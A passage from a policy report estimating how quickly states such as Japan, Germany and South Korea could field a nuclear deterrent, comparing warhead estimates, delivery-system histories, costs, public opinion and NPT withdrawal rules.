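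Outsiders disagree less about shorter-range missiles. According to the Miami Herald's *North Korea nuclear arsenal seen expanding rapidly, report says*, American and South Korean analysts judged in April 2026 that North Korea had moved beyond possessing nuclear weapons to deploying them operationally. Shin Seung-ki, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), a state-funded institute in Seoul, is more cautious. In Segye Ilbo's *北 운용 핵탄두 상당히 증가* (2026), a report of a forum that December, he estimates that North Korea produced only a small number of warheads under its previous five-year defence plan, and that their maturity in that period was between a prototype and a first production model. If he is right, North Korea was still in the early stages of production about fifteen years after its first test, though he thinks the number of usable warheads has since grown considerably.

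### What outsiders have to go on

A nuclear test is the firmest evidence, but although monitoring stations can detect an underground explosion and roughly estimate its power, they can't determine whether the device would have fitted on a missile. North Korea claims that its small warhead fits more than ten types of weapon, according to The Asia Business Daily's 2024 article *Possibility of Securing Fissile Materials Such as Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. The article discussed the possibility of a small test to prove this. Laderman and colleagues, whose research runs to June 2026, still count six North Korean tests, all before that warhead appeared in public.

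Displays are weaker evidence because the government chooses what to show. On 25 November 2026 Kim toured nuclear material and weapons research facilities. *What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals about his stance* (Panda, 2026) calls this his most significant inspection of warheads since 2023. State media did not identify the sites (Asharq Al-Awsat, *NKorea's Kim Urges Wider Tactical Nuclear Weapons Deployment on Facility Tour*, 2026). Photographs can suggest how large a warhead is meant to be, but they cannot show that it works or even that it is real. Kim also had an audience in mind, since he had just ignored Donald Trump's offer to meet (PBS News, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*, 2026).

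Secret intelligence also has a mixed record. In November 1993 an American estimate put the chance that North Korea already had one or two bombs at better than even, and by 2002 the CIA was telling Congress outright that it did. Hymans cites reports that documents North Korea handed over in 2008 undermined the estimate by indicating that the country had not obtained the plutonium in time. American policy may therefore have been based for roughly fifteen years on weapons that did not exist.

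Laderman and colleagues recommend distinguishing what a government declares, what outsiders infer it can do, and what is technically possible. Estimates of North Korea's arsenal show why. SIPRI's figure rose from up to 30 warheads to up to 50 in a single year (Radio Free Asia, *North Korea estimated to possess up to 50 nuclear weapons*, 2024), and most recently from 50 to 60 (The Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2026). A KIDA estimate is more than twice as high (Jung, *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, 2025). Trump and South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, gave different figures within a day of each other (The Korea Times, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026).

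| Date | Who gave the estimate | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | DIA, according to the *Washington Post* | Up to 60 |
| 2023 | SIPRI | Up to 30 |
| 2024 | SIPRI | Up to 50 |
| November 2025 | KIDA | 127 to 150 |
| January 2026 | SIPRI | About 60 |
| August 2026 | Donald Trump | 57 |
| August 2026 | Ahn Gyu-back, citing a private institute | 80 to 120 |

The highest figure comes from estimates of how much fissile material North Korea can produce. Kristensen and Korda think that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads but has material for at least 90. Governments do not always turn all their material into weapons. Laderman and colleagues note that the United States once produced more than its forces needed, and they warn against inferring the size of an arsenal from the supply of material. Shin's view that production was small until recently also fits poorly with the much higher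 estimate from his own institute.

The table does not reliably show how fast the arsenal has grown. Read as a single series, it would imply that North Korea lost half its warheads between 2017 and 2023. SIPRI's figures are more consistent, but SIPRI calls them approximate, and some of the doubling since 2023 may reflect better information rather than new warheads.

### Does a state need to test?

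Before 2006, people disagreed about whether North Korea was nuclear-armed partly because they disagreed about whether having fissile material was enough or a test was needed. In the 1970s, Albert Wohlstetter had argued for counting fissile material as enough, because a government that could have a usable bomb within days or hours could threaten its neighbours much as a nuclear power could, and so in effect already had one. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, similarly replied "What's the difference?" when asked in 2004 whether North Korea had made weapons or only the material for them.

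Hymans and Gratias (2013) find that this dispute underlies the disagreement between Benjamin Netanyahu and Barack Obama over Iran policy. Netanyahu's position assumed that having enough highly enriched uranium was as good as having a bomb, while Obama's assumed that Iran would carry out a test when it was ready to build an arsenal. Hymans reports that some advocates of stricter controls go further and would read the NPT as barring states without nuclear weapons from even having plants that can quickly produce the material for a bomb, which would put Japan in breach already.

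Hymans answers ElBaradei by pointing to North Korea's 2006 test. Washington had treated the country as nuclear-armed for years because of the fissile material it was presumed to have, but the explosion was weak. Hymans also worries about how equating material with a weapon affects other governments. He argues that leaders have held back partly because they see building the bomb as a momentous choice. If the world considered Japan nuclear-armed because it owns plutonium, a Japanese government might accept that status without ever having faced the choice.

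He concedes that a test is also an imperfect marker. After its 1998 tests, India needed at least another year of work before it could credibly claim even a minimal force. Israel has apparently never tested, although most experts think it has a large and sophisticated arsenal. He therefore asks why a government would choose to test or not.

A test advertises a bomb better than any announcement, so a government that wants to deter an enemy has good reason to conduct one. A government that fields weapons without testing gives up some of that deterrent effect but keeps the possibility of surprise, and Hymans takes this choice as a sign of offensive plans. Scholars often find that armed forces favour offensive strategies more than civilian leaders do, so he expects civilian-run programmes to test almost always before they field a weapon and military-run programmes to skip the test occasionally.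 He checked this against the ten states generally believed to have built nuclear weapons. All the civilian-run programmes tested first, as did at least three of the six military-run ones.

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only ten cases, and Hymans presents the idea only as a starting point. Israel also fits his explanation awkwardly. Historians usually connect its silence with a 1969 understanding with Washington that Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons. That looks more like a way to avoid trouble with an ally than preparation for a surprise attack, and Japan or Germany might have the same motive.

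Israel also shows that an untested arsenal can deter. Other governments believe that its weapons exist, and an adversary that cannot rule out a working bomb may have to act as though it faced one. Hymans argues that this arrangement sends unclear signals to adversaries, stunts debate about strategy at home and creates a secret part of the state that weakens Israeli democracy. Foreign governments might fairly easily believe that an untested Japanese warhead would work, because Japanese industry has a strong reputation and Chinese officials already claim that Japan is weeks from a bomb. Japan's own commanders might be harder to convince, since they would have to plan a war around the warhead.

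Even repeated tests do not settle a state's status. The NPT's 1967 cut-off date keeps North Korea out of the recognised group however many tests it conducts. Mishra (2020), in *Toward a Nuclear Recognition Threshold*, finds no clear answer in international law on when such a state counts as nuclear-armed in practice, and worries that Washington might grant North Korea legitimacy by accident. Asked in August 2026 whether Seoul recognised the North's arsenal, Ahn told parliament, "We can never officially acknowledge that." *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone* (Zwirko, 2026) reports that Kim said in November he was not seeking recognition from anyone.

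### What analysts add for developed states

Analysts agree that a state such as Japan, Germany or South Korea would need extra time to turn a first device into a missile warhead, but they rarely say how much. Levite and Dalton, for example, give no estimate. In StratNews Global's *What happens if South Korea develops nuclear weapons*, one specialist says some South Korean experts speak of a weapon within six months, while others estimate at least a year. Another specialist lists miniaturisation as a further requirement but doesn't say how long it would take.

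The most specific source, the 2006 Japanese study, estimated that Japan would need three to five years and hundreds of engineers just to build a prototype of a small warhead, according to DefenceTalk (2006). Putting warheads into service would therefore have taken longer. The estimate contradicted Japanese officials, who had said after North Korea's first test that Japan could build nuclear weapons quickly if it chose to.

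For Germany, the closest thing to a separate figure for this step is the difference between Rainer Moormann's two estimates, though he may not have intended it as one.

A developed state might need only a short interval, because its industry is far better than China's was in 1966 or North Korea's is now, and Japan already builds large rockets. Laderman and colleagues think that even North Korea gained from starting late, since it could follow others' path. But both China and North Korea learned by testing. China's 1966 explosion of a missile warhead was its fourth nuclear test, and North Korea had carried out five by the time the DIA credited it with warheads for intercontinental missiles.

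A developed state might have to manage without nuclear tests, as Swan assumes Germany would. But if Hymans is right about civilian-run programmes, a German or Japanese government would be very reluctant to field an untested warhead. It would have to accept either the diplomatic consequences of a test or more doubt about its weapons than almost any civilian government has before.

Jennifer Kavanagh estimates on the Defense Priorities website that Japan would need a "couple of years" to build a missile warhead, the shortest estimate from a named analyst. China took about that long to get from its first nuclear explosion to its missile warhead, with two other tests in between, but Kavanagh's estimate would also have to cover building the first device.

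## Aircraft, missiles and submarines

A warhead that fits a missile is of little use if an enemy can destroy the missile on the ground. Michiru Nishida worries that a small early Japanese force would tempt an enemy to strike first and push Tokyo towards using its weapons early. The same worry applies to a handful of German warheads at one or two bases. A few exposed weapons could therefore make war more likely than having none. For this reason, the analysts who give the longest estimates measure breakout time until the state has second-strike capability, meaning it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

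Albert Wohlstetter, whose team later put Japan within a year of a bomb, argued in a 1959 article that deterrence depends on what would survive a surprise attack, and that even the United States could not take this survival for granted. According to RUSI's *Bahamian Rhapsody*, some American officials in the early 1960s thought small national nuclear forces were inherently dangerous because they were vulnerable and not very credible. Those officials also disliked the idea of allies having their own bombs, which may have influenced their judgement.

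Some French insiders agreed with them. *Unfit for purpose*, a reassessment of the early French force by Benoît Pelopidas and Sébastien Philippe, quotes a top-secret note to Charles de Gaulle from Francis Perrin, one of the two heads of the atomic energy commission. In July 1959, more than six months before France's first test, Perrin warned that a small number of weapons could create "a dangerous illusion of force and independence" and would make France more vulnerable.

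### The European Nuclear Study Group on Germany

*Mind the Deterrence Gap* (Bunde, Davis et al., 2026), a report by the eleven specialists of the European Nuclear Study Group, makes the fullest recent case of this kind. It compares five ways for Europe to deter Russia and concludes that none is good. The group finds that Germany, despite closing its power reactors, is one of the few European countries with the expertise, industry and access to enrichment to develop a limited number of warheads. It also thinks German defence companies could supply delivery systems for a basic deterrent, but says a secure second-strike capability would be "far more demanding and time-consuming".

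The group does not say how much more time it would take, and few people have tried to estimate it. Roderich Kiesewetter's estimate of ten years and Michael Rühle's of 20 or more are still the main figures for Germany, and neither has published a detailed schedule. The finding therefore helps to rank the goals but not to estimate when each could be reached.

The group also complains that supporters of a national bomb rarely explain what it would do. Bunde and colleagues borrow another writer's phrase, "capability without a concept", to describe the German or Polish bomb in most proposals. A government would have to decide which attacks its weapons were meant to deter, what it would threaten in reply and who would give the order. These decisions affect the timetable, because a force meant only to deter the destruction of Berlin could be much smaller than one meant to answer a limited nuclear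 strike on a Baltic ally.

A state can build nuclear weapons before it has a strategy for them, as France did. The French government had already ordered 50 Mirage IV bombers when General André Puget, chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, told the prime minister in November 1961 that none of the service chiefs had done a worthwhile study of which systems France needed. Pelopidas and Philippe report that one French nuclear official has called the result "a program without a strategy". They think this lack of strategy helps explain why the first generation of weapons suited French purposes so badly.

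A survivable force also needs ways to detect an attack and pass on orders during one. Bunde and colleagues note that Europe has no adequate satellite system of its own for spotting missile launches, although France and Germany agreed in October 2025 to develop early warning together. They make this point about a shared European arsenal, but it applies at least as strongly to a German one.

They judge that a national arsenal would be vulnerable in its early years but potentially credible later, and that in the long run it could add significantly to Europe's defences. Much therefore depends on how the country would get through those early years. Ellison, Zilincik and Sweijs (2025), in *From the Euronuke to a Nuclear Weapon Free Zone*, call new national arsenals arguably the most extreme option for Europe, partly because they risk Russian escalation.

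### What each part of a triad adds

A nuclear triad is a force that can deliver weapons from land, sea and air. Aircraft are usually the easiest part to start with, because the air force already has some. A government can disperse them visibly as a warning and call them back after take-off. France still uses aircraft as a warning, and Newsday describes the nuclear missile carried by French Rafale jets as a final one before a possible large-scale nuclear war. But an enemy knows where the airfields are, and the aircraft would have to get past its air defences.

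Land-based missiles are quick to launch and hard to stop in flight. Silos are easy to find, but attacking a large number of them would use up many of the enemy's warheads. Mobile launchers are harder to find but need room to move. Gilli and Nicoli (2025) argue in *How can Europe's nuclear deterrence trilemma be resolved?*, a working paper for the think tank Bruegel, that better sensors have made land-based weapons the most vulnerable part of the triad. They also expect fierce local protests in crowded European countries, where such missiles would expose large populations to a counter-strike.

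Submarines are the usual way to protect nuclear weapons from attack, because an enemy cannot easily find them. A state needs several to keep one constantly at sea, since some are always in port for repairs. France has four and normally has one or two on patrol.

Britain relies only on submarines to deliver its nuclear weapons. Its V-bombers, the jets that first carried them, faced obsolescence by the mid-1960s. The government had planned to replace the bombers with Blue Streak, a land-based missile, but cancelled it in 1960 because its costs were rising and it was vulnerable to a first strike, according to The National Archives' *HMS Resolution*.

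France had nuclear-armed aircraft, land-based missiles and submarines for about a quarter of a century, then gave up the land-based missiles. These were in silos on the Plateau d'Albion in the south, and were meant to answer a surprise attack by striking Soviet territory as a last warning. After the Soviet Union collapsed, France decided it no longer needed them and deactivated them in 1996 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *France's Nuclear Inventory* (2020)). De Gaulle had thought two of the three parts of the force unnecessary, but Pelopidas and Philippe write that officials ignored him.

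A new nuclear state would therefore not need a triad. Britain and France are established nuclear powers without one. Both have changed their nuclear forces over time but kept their ballistic missile submarines, the part an enemy is least likely to destroy.

### From first test to first patrol

The table gives the time from each state's first nuclear test to its first aircraft, land-based missiles and submarine patrol. China and India have said less than Britain and France about when their forces were ready, so their dates are less certain.

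| State | First test | Aircraft | Land-based missiles | Submarine patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | October 1952 | About 1955 (3 years) | None of its own | June 1968 (nearly 16 years) |
| France | February 1960 | October 1964 (under 5 years) | 1971 (11 years) | 1972 (12 years) |
| China | October 1964 | Test drop in May 1965 (7 months) | Test with a live warhead in October 1966 (2 years) | About 2015 (about 50 years) |
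| India | May 1974 | Mid-1990s (about 20 years) | 2003 (29 years) | 2018 (44 years) |

Britain had bombs before it had aircraft to carry them. The first bomb reached the air force base at Wittering on 7 November 1953, according to a British Academy chronology, but Forces News reports that Britain could not deploy its bombs for about two more years.

Outside help mattered most for Britain's submarines. By 1962 the V-bombers were ageing and Britain had no replacement in development. That December in Nassau, President Kennedy agreed with Prime Minister Harold Macmillan to supply Britain with American Polaris missiles, and a formal agreement followed in 1963 (UK government). Britain designed and built the submarines itself, starting in 1964. The first, HMS Resolution, began patrols in June 1968, four months after its first test firing of a Polaris missile (CVCE's *HMS Resolution, British nuclear-powered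 ballistic missile submarine*). All four submarines were operational by December 1969 (UK Defence Journal's *Royal Navy marks 50 years of submarine based nuclear weapons on patrol*).

The 16 years in the table are a poor measure of how long the work took, because Britain did not choose a submarine force until ten years after its first test. The United States then sold it a finished missile, which allowed Britain to get a submarine force on patrol in five and a half years. Britain still leases its Trident missiles from the United States.

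France put its first nuclear-armed Mirage IV on alert on 8 October 1964, according to the French veterans' federation FARAC. Aircraft came first because France had no experience of long-range missiles. France signed the contract for the Mirage IV prototype in April 1957, almost three years before its first nuclear test, so work on the bomber and the bomb overlapped. The bomber still depended on the United States, which sold France 12 tanker aircraft to refuel it in flight. *55 ans Alerte Nucleaire* (2020), a history by ANFAS, the association of the strategic air forces, dates the land-based missiles to the period that began in 1971.

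According to Newsday, France has had at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times since 1972. Pelopidas and Philippe put the date later, writing that France could keep up continuous patrols only after its third submarine entered service, and that it had no independent or credible deterrent "until 1974 at the earliest". That was 14 years after its first test and ten years after its first bomber went on alert.

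Pelopidas and Philippe base their case against the bombers partly on French documents. In a classified note of April 1959, the air force chief of staff estimated that France would need at least 316 bombers to get through Soviet air defences on its own. He considered that unrealistic and assumed that France would attack alongside the United States and Britain with about 40. France built a force of about that size. Pelopidas and Philippe add that no relevant ally or adversary believed French nuclear threats in those years, although it's hard to be sure what Soviet leaders would have risked in a war.

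China's early dates are for tests, and dropping a bomb in a test does not show that a bomber force is ready for war. The aircraft was a Soviet design, and the Soviet Union also helped with missiles until it withdrew its advisers in 1960. China's first ballistic missile submarine entered service in the 1980s but made no known deterrent patrols. American officials did not report patrols by a newer class until around 2015.

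India's intervals look very long because it waited decades after its 1974 explosion to build an arsenal. Most accounts date its first usable air-delivered weapon, carried by combat aircraft bought from France, to the mid-1990s. Its first nuclear-powered submarine, INS Arihant, made its first patrol more than 14 years after construction began, as Wilson Grossman-Trawick notes in *South Korea Could Build Nuclear Submarines, But It Shouldn’t* (2026). India built it with Russian help and decades of civil reactor experience.

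None of these states had its own submarines on patrol within ten years of its first test, but political choices explain much of the delay. A Japanese or German government that wanted submarines from the start could begin work on them before it had a bomb, as France did with its bomber, so construction times are more relevant to it than the dates in the table. Resolution, which carried bought missiles, began patrols about four years after construction started, while Arihant took more than 14 years.

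### What developed states have today

Germany, Japan and South Korea all have modern combat aircraft, so they would not face Britain's problem of the early 1950s. Germany trains for a nuclear mission under NATO's nuclear sharing. It is replacing the Tornado jets it uses for this with American F-35s, and in 2022 the German defence ministry priced 35 of them at about €8.3 billion. But the bombs belong to the United States, American personnel look after them, and nobody can use them without the American president's authorisation. A German government that built its own bomb against Washington's wishes might struggle to keep its American aircraft flying.

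Space launchers are often mentioned alongside aircraft. Daniel Sneider counts Japan's satellite programme among its assets, and South Korea put a satellite into orbit with its own rocket in 2022. Experience with large rockets should shorten missile development, but it does less to help missiles survive an attack, because satellite launchers fly from a few well-known sites. The 2006 Japanese government study counted delivery among the main difficulties, although Japan had been launching satellites since 1970.

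South Korea is further ahead at sea than either of the others. In September 2021 it became the first country without nuclear weapons to launch a ballistic missile from a submerged submarine. It has 21 conventionally powered submarines (Army Recognition), and the newest class carries ballistic missiles (Davenport 2026, *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*). All of these missiles have conventional warheads.

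Ranking the three threshold states by how soon each could send a deterrent to sea would give a different order from ranking them by fissile material. Most estimates put Japan closest to a first device because of its plutonium, but South Korea already has submarines that can launch ballistic missiles and Japan does not.

### South Korea's submarine plan

On 26 May 2026 South Korea's defence ministry published its first basic plan for nuclear-powered submarines. According to the translation in Naval News' *South Korea Unveils Historic Plan to Build First Nuclear-Powered Submarine*, the ministry expects ten years of construction and more than thirty of operation. It aims to launch the first submarine in the mid-2030s and put it into service after the late 2030s.

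Seoul plans to arm these attack submarines with conventional weapons only and to use them mainly to track North Korea's submarines. In the same plan, South Korea promises not to possess or develop nuclear weapons, and the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, called the project "entirely unrelated to the possession or use of nuclear weapons" (Navy Leaders' *South Korea To Build Nuclear-Powered Submarine* (2026)). This report cites the plan only as evidence of how long a rich industrial country expects to need to build a nuclear-powered submarine.

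South Korea is well placed to build nuclear-powered submarines, with a large civil nuclear sector and a shipbuilding industry second only to China's in market share. Its navy began an earlier project in 2003. The United States, which long discouraged the idea, now supports it. To save time, the government exempted the current project from the usual feasibility study in August, and a committee of the arms procurement agency approved the basic plan on 6 November. The project will formally begin in 2027, and the agency hopes to sign a contract with a builder by the end of that year (The Korea Times' *Arms review committee approves plan for nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026)). Even on this accelerated schedule, the first submarine is more than a decade from service.

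South Korea's nuclear submarine schedule may slip. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that Seoul has not secured the reactor fuel it wants from the United States. Their current nuclear agreement covers only civil uses, so the two countries need a separate one, and by November they had held only one vice-ministerial consultation. Eliot Kang, a former American assistant secretary of state, thinks the agreement could take more than a year because it needs support in Congress (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Democrats won both chambers in November, and some South Korean analysts expect them to look harder at any transfer of nuclear technology.

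Grossman-Trawick doubts that South Korea's success with reactors and ships will carry over directly to naval reactors. A naval reactor has to work in a small space under extreme conditions for decades, and its builders need separate regulations, training and qualifications. He points to the Mutsu, a Japanese nuclear-powered cargo ship of the 1970s, whose maiden voyage came 16 years late. He opposes the South Korean project, mostly because he thinks it a bad use of money, so he has a reason to stress the difficulties. But the Mutsu is a fair warning about Japan in particular, since it was part of a civil programme that no foreign government was trying to stop.

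Gilli and Nicoli are even more pessimistic, and think European countries other than France and Britain would need 20 to 30 years of investment to build nuclear-powered submarines. South Korea's timetable is much shorter, so Gilli and Nicoli's range may be too long for a country with excellent shipyards, or Seoul may be too optimistic. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because South Korea has approved only its first group of submarines. A deterrent force would also need long-range missiles, nuclear warheads and a secure way to send orders to a submerged crew.

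Some people in Seoul also worry about the gap before the submarines arrive. Park (2026), in *South Korea’s nuclear submarine push raises questions over near-term defenses*, describes how hard it is to maintain existing naval defences while North Korea modernises its fleet and South Korea commits large sums to submarines it will not have for over a decade. A government building a nuclear force would face the same problem, and would also risk its neighbours acting before the submarines were ready.

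### What a force costs

Published cost estimates for a warhead are much lower than those for a submarine force. The 2006 Japanese study estimated that developing nuclear weapons would cost up to $2.5 billion. Gilli and Nicoli collected the figures below for Britain and France, in 2024 euros, and used them to estimate the cost of a modest European force.

| Force | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
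| Britain | Original Trident programme | Nearly €30 billion |
| Britain | Modernisation, including four new submarines | About €50 billion |
| Britain | Running costs | About €3.6 billion a year |
| France | Second-generation submarines | About €24 billion |
| France | Four new submarines, according to anonymous defence sources | About €47 billion |
| France | Running costs, submarines and aircraft | €4.9 billion to €5.6 billion a year |
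| Hypothetical European force | Submarines | At least €50 billion |
| Hypothetical European force | Missiles | At least €5 billion |
| Hypothetical European force | Running costs | At least €5 billion a year |

The European estimate excludes warheads and assumes that Europe could use existing French or British technology. Gilli and Nicoli call that assumption generous. A country working alone would have to pay for the development that France and Britain finished long ago. Their French figures are also uncertain, because the cost of the new submarines is a state secret.

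South Korea has not finalized its submarine budget. The Korea Times cites media reports of 28.9 trillion won ($21.3 billion) for at least three submarines, a figure that excludes the cost of a nuclear deterrent.

Germany could probably find such sums, but Bunde and colleagues, like Swan, expect a nuclear programme to compete with conventional forces for money. They think a medium-sized country such as Poland would struggle to pay at all. Yet more money does not seem to speed up the work much. Gilli and Nicoli note that shipyards have limited space and workforces, and expect that even new orders from France and Britain would not add to their forces until the 2040s.

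### Could a smaller force deter sooner?

A government that could not wait for submarines might rely on aircraft and mobile missiles. Its supporters would say that the second-strike argument overstates what deterrence requires. In their view, doubt that a first strike would destroy every weapon is enough to deter an enemy, because few leaders would risk losing a city.

In *Europe’s Nuclear Deterrent*, the British strategist Lawrence Freedman complains that analysts quickly test small forces against the most extreme scenarios, "when they will inevitably be found wanting". The weapons are meant to keep those scenarios from arising, and he thinks modest forces can do that. De Gaulle similarly thought France needed only to convince an attacker that the damage would outweigh the prize. But Freedman is writing about Britain and France, which already have submarines at sea, so his argument applies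 only in part to a country starting from nothing.

Pakistan and North Korea are better examples. Both rely mainly on missiles they can move by road, and neither has a fleet of nuclear-armed submarines on regular patrol. Nobody has tried to disarm either by force since its first test. SIPRI dates the oldest missile in Pakistan's present force to four years after the country's 1998 tests. If having that missile counts as a working deterrent, the time from a first bomb to a useful force could be years rather than decades.

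Pakistan and North Korea are weaker comparisons for Germany and Japan because they have mountains and sparsely populated areas in which to hide launchers, and their governments do not have to ask local people for permission. A German government that sent nuclear missiles around its motorways would meet the kind of opposition Gilli and Nicoli expect. North Korea could also threaten Seoul with conventional artillery long before it had a bomb, which gave it some protection while it built its arsenal.

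Conventional submarines might offer a compromise. They are smaller, cheaper and quieter than nuclear-powered ones, and Germany builds them for export. Israel reportedly arms its German-made submarines with nuclear cruise missiles. Gilli and Nicoli think several European countries could jointly develop such a force, though they say it would not reduce Russia's advantage in long-range weapons. They give no timetable. Bunde and colleagues think German industry could equip a basic deterrent, but they do not give a timetable either.

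France is the closest precedent for a developed country with a small, exposed force. It relied on its Mirage bombers from 1964 until its missiles and submarines arrived, and no one attacked it. But France was still allied with the United States, and its leaders counted on that. In May 1962 the French ambassador in Washington wrote that the force was mostly meant to trigger the use of American weapons, and the following year de Gaulle told a minister that it was "the starter". A small arsenal may work well to pull in a powerful ally, but Japan or Germany would most likely build one because they had stopped believing that the ally would come.

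## Law, detection and the reaction of other states

Breakout estimates mostly assume that a government has already decided to build a weapon and meets no resistance. A government in Tokyo, Berlin or Seoul would have to win domestic support, leave or break at least one treaty, expect inspectors and journalists to notice, and deal with the response from other countries. These steps could overlap or come in a different order, since inspectors might find a programme before the government announced it. Some would add weeks or months, and others could end the attempt.

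### The decision at home

Japan's best-known restraint is a political promise, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, which its governments have followed since 1967. Under them, Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Parliament endorsed the principles in a 1971 resolution, but they are not a law. The legal ban is in the Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955, which limits nuclear research, development and use to peaceful purposes. An ordinary majority in parliament could amend the Act. Japanese governments have also long maintained that the constitution does not forbid a minimal nuclear force for self-defence, so on their reading they would not need to amend the constitution to build one.

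Sanae Takaichi wanted to revise the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan long before she became prime minister in October 2025, and her progress gives some idea of how fast Japanese nuclear policy changes. A year later she told parliament that Japan still upheld its three non-nuclear principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording in three security documents, which the government plans to revise by the end of 2026. Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) cites the *Nikkei* newspaper for the remark. Xinhua's *Japan defense chief renews calls for debate on reviewing non-nuclear principles* (2026) reports that her defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, again called for an open debate in November.

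*Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), a Jiji Press report, describes a narrow exception under discussion that would keep the principles but let nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. The exception would draw on a 2010 statement by Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister. He said that if Japan's security depended on a temporary port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government would have to decide at the risk of its political future and explain itself to the public.

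None of this would give Japan its own bomb, and it might even weaken the case for one by making American protection look firmer. Xinhua, China's state news agency, stresses public alarm in Japan, and Beijing has its own reasons to do so. But Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) also relays an *Asahi Shimbun* report that a plan to drop the principles from the preamble to Japan's arms-export rules had raised doubts within the ruling party. If a prime minister needs more than a year to settle whether American nuclear weapons may visit, deciding to build Japanese ones would probably take much longer, at least in calm conditions.

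Germany may face a higher obstacle. Philipp Rombach (2025), in *No, Germany is not getting the Bomb. Why should it?*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, claims that any nuclear weapons programme would require a constitutional change, and so a two-thirds majority. He expects the Greens and the Left to refuse and thinks the governing conservatives and Social Democrats are unlikely to support the change, which would leave a few lawmakers from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) to back it.

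Rombach does not say which article of the constitution would have to change, and no article expressly bans nuclear weapons. The explicit ban is in an ordinary statute, the War Weapons Control Act, which a simple majority could amend. A lawyer could still argue that the constitution rules out nuclear weapons, because it gives parliament the power to legislate on nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and does not mention any other kind. Rombach's claim is plausible, but the constitutional court would probably have to settle it.

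If he is right, the need for a two-thirds majority would either stop the attempt or hardly delay it. In March 2025 Germany amended its constitution to free most defence spending from the debt limit. That change needed the same majority, and it took less than three weeks because the parties had agreed to it. Without such an agreement, a chancellor would have to wait for another election.

### What the polls asked

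Much of the argument about domestic politics rests on opinion polls that asked quite different questions. The Polish results below and the YouGov poll come from Bunde and colleagues. The March 2025 result for Germany comes from Defense News' *Most Germans want Europe to have its own nuclear umbrella, poll finds* (2025), and the September result comes from Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse 2025/2026* (2025).

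| Country and date | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, December 2024 | Whether Poland should work on producing its own nuclear weapons | 49% | 35% |
| Poland, February 2025 | Whether Poland should have nuclear weapons | 52.9% | Not reported |
| Germany, March 2025 | Whether Germany should develop its own (exact wording not reported) | Not reported | 64% |
| Germany, April 2025 | Support or oppose "developing and maintaining its own nuclear arsenal" | 34% | 49% |
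| Germany, September 2025 | "Should Germany acquire its own nuclear weapons in the future?" | 17% | 82% |

German opposition ranges from 49 to 82 per cent across polls, but this does not prove that opinion swung during 2025. In YouGov's poll, 17 per cent of Germans had no view, while in the September telephone survey of 1,503 people only one per cent were undecided. Unsure people may say no when an interviewer wants a yes or a no, which would make the opposition look firmer than it is.

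The September survey also found that 62 per cent thought Germany could no longer rely on the American nuclear umbrella, and that 75 per cent wanted one from France and the United Kingdom. Doubts about Washington had therefore not turned into support for a German bomb. Bunde and colleagues report a different trend in an October 2025 survey for the Munich Security Conference. Among Germans who wanted some form of nuclear deterrence, more preferred a national weapon than continued reliance on the United States, which was not the case five years earlier. Nearly half of this group still preferred a French and British arrangement. Bunde and colleagues think that broad support for a German bomb would require another major shock and leaders willing to argue for it.

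The most recent evidence for Japan and South Korea comes from a survey of elites that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington published on 18 June 2026. The respondents were officials, members of parliament, academics, think-tank experts and company executives, who answered by the end of October 2025. Dang (2026), in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, reports that 75 per cent of the South Koreans and nearly 80 per cent of the Japanese opposed their country acquiring nuclear weapons or were uncertain. Combining the two groups makes opposition look stronger, since a crisis might persuade those who are uncertain. The South Korean figure is also a poor guide to the views of the general public, which mostly favours a bomb.

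The survey also found that if either country went nuclear, support in the other could rise quickly. The CSIS experts thought this might have a greater effect than a cut in American troops. The domestic debate in Tokyo could therefore be much shorter if Seoul had already decided to go nuclear, and vice versa.

Public opposition does not always stop a government. West Germany accepted American Pershing II missiles in 1983 despite mass protests, but its government had a parliamentary majority for them. Nobody has come close to assembling a majority for a German bomb.

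### Leaving the NPT

A government that had overcome domestic opposition would still have to deal with the NPT. Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and the UN Security Council, with a statement of those events. The withdrawing state judges for itself whether they are serious enough, and nothing in the text, published by the UN's disarmament office as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, allows anyone to refuse the withdrawal.

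Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the NPT's withdrawal clause to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The NPT's drafters kept the earlier clause's wording and added the notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons. They presumably wanted the Council to have time to respond before a withdrawal took effect.

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. According to an IAEA account, it gave notice on 12 March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and suspended its withdrawal that June. It later expelled the inspectors, who left on 31 December 2002, and on 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal was immediate. RFE/RL reported at the time that North Korea argued it owed only one more day of notice, because it had suspended the 1993 withdrawal one day before the deadline. Its official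 statement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2003), also said that it was free of its safeguards agreement. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* notes that the government denied any intention to produce nuclear weapons "at this stage".

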